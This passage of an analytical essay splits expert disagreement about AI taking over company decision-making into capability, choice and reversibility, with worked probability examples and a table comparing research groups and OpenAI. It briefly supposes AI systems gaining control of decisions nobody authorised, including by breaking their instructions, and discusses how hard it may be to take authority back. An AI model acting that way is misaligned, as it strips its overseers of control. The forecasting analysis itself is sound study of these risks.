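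His forecast is the same either way. But if the first forecaster takes it for granted that a capable system could prove itself, her numbers don't change. With his new numbers, the same averaging method then attributes only 0.09 of the gap to capability and 0.30 to choice. Neither forecaster has changed their mind, but a dispute that had seemed slightly more about capability is now more than three-quarters about choice.

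Choice also affects capability, because people decide whether to build the systems. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September 2026 Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Given his role, the essay is partly lobbying, but OpenAI did pause some of its training.

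Suppose the first forecaster's 0.9, like the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, assumes no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce the figure to 0.4, her overall chance of a capable system is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

The fall of 0.15 comes entirely from what people might choose, but someone who saw only her final numbers would think she had less confidence in the technology.

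Finally, AI can gain control of decisions that nobody authorised it to make, through routine deference or because a system breaks its instructions. Suppose the first forecaster thinks that, where no company openly appoints an AI, there is still a 10% chance that AI will come to make most of a large company's important decisions anyway. The second thinks this chance is 40%, because he expects busy executives to approve whatever they are shown. The chances that AI ends up deciding are then:

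First forecaster: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.505

Second forecaster: 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.4 = 0.436

The gap between the two forecasters has fallen from 0.39 to about 0.07. They disagree strongly about who will have the title of chief executive, but hardly at all about who will make the decisions. Debating only whether companies would appoint AI chief executives would obscure how much they agree.

### Where each position stands

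Framing the dispute as capability or choice also leaves out whether people could take authority back from AI, which greatly affects how worried they should be. The table shows where the main positions stand on all three questions.

| Position | Capability | Choice | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 | People could slow down, but a race makes this hard | Poor once AI is far beyond people, so proof of alignment must come first |
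| Narayanan and Kapoor | Capability keeps growing, but its effects take decades | People have wide choice, unless AI research becomes a closed loop | Good if people limit AI's power and keep checking its work |
| Barnett and colleagues | AI will be able to do every job | People can delay full automation but not prevent it | A country that gave up AI would fall far behind |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI could replace most human work | Choice shrinks as companies and governments stop needing people | Gets worse over time, even if no AI seizes power |
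| Weston and Foerster | Depends partly on which skills developers train | Developers can build AI to work with people | Better if people's own research skills keep improving |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | AI already does some research tasks that take people days | Companies should slow or stop when safeguards are inadequate | Depends on stopping before the danger becomes unacceptable |

Barnett and colleagues come closest to saying that only capability matters. Weston and Foerster disagree with them mainly about choice, since both groups take very capable AI seriously. OpenAI's position is harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki reject complete automation but still want to build an automated AI researcher. These views are compatible if people keep directing the AI researcher's work, the arrangement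 that competition would put under most pressure.

Like Barnett and colleagues, the AI Futures Project expects very capable AI, so the two are often grouped together. But Barnett and colleagues treat the outcome as nearly fixed, while the AI Futures Project spent part of 2026 writing proposals to change it. According to Lifland and colleagues, these included *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post on how to regulate AI within the United States.

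The AI Futures Project and Narayanan now largely agree on how to handle fully automated AI research in the near term. Both would keep people involved and make sure outsiders could see what the companies were doing. They would disagree if developers ever produced convincing proof that an AI was aligned, because Narayanan would still want people at enough points in the process to correct it.
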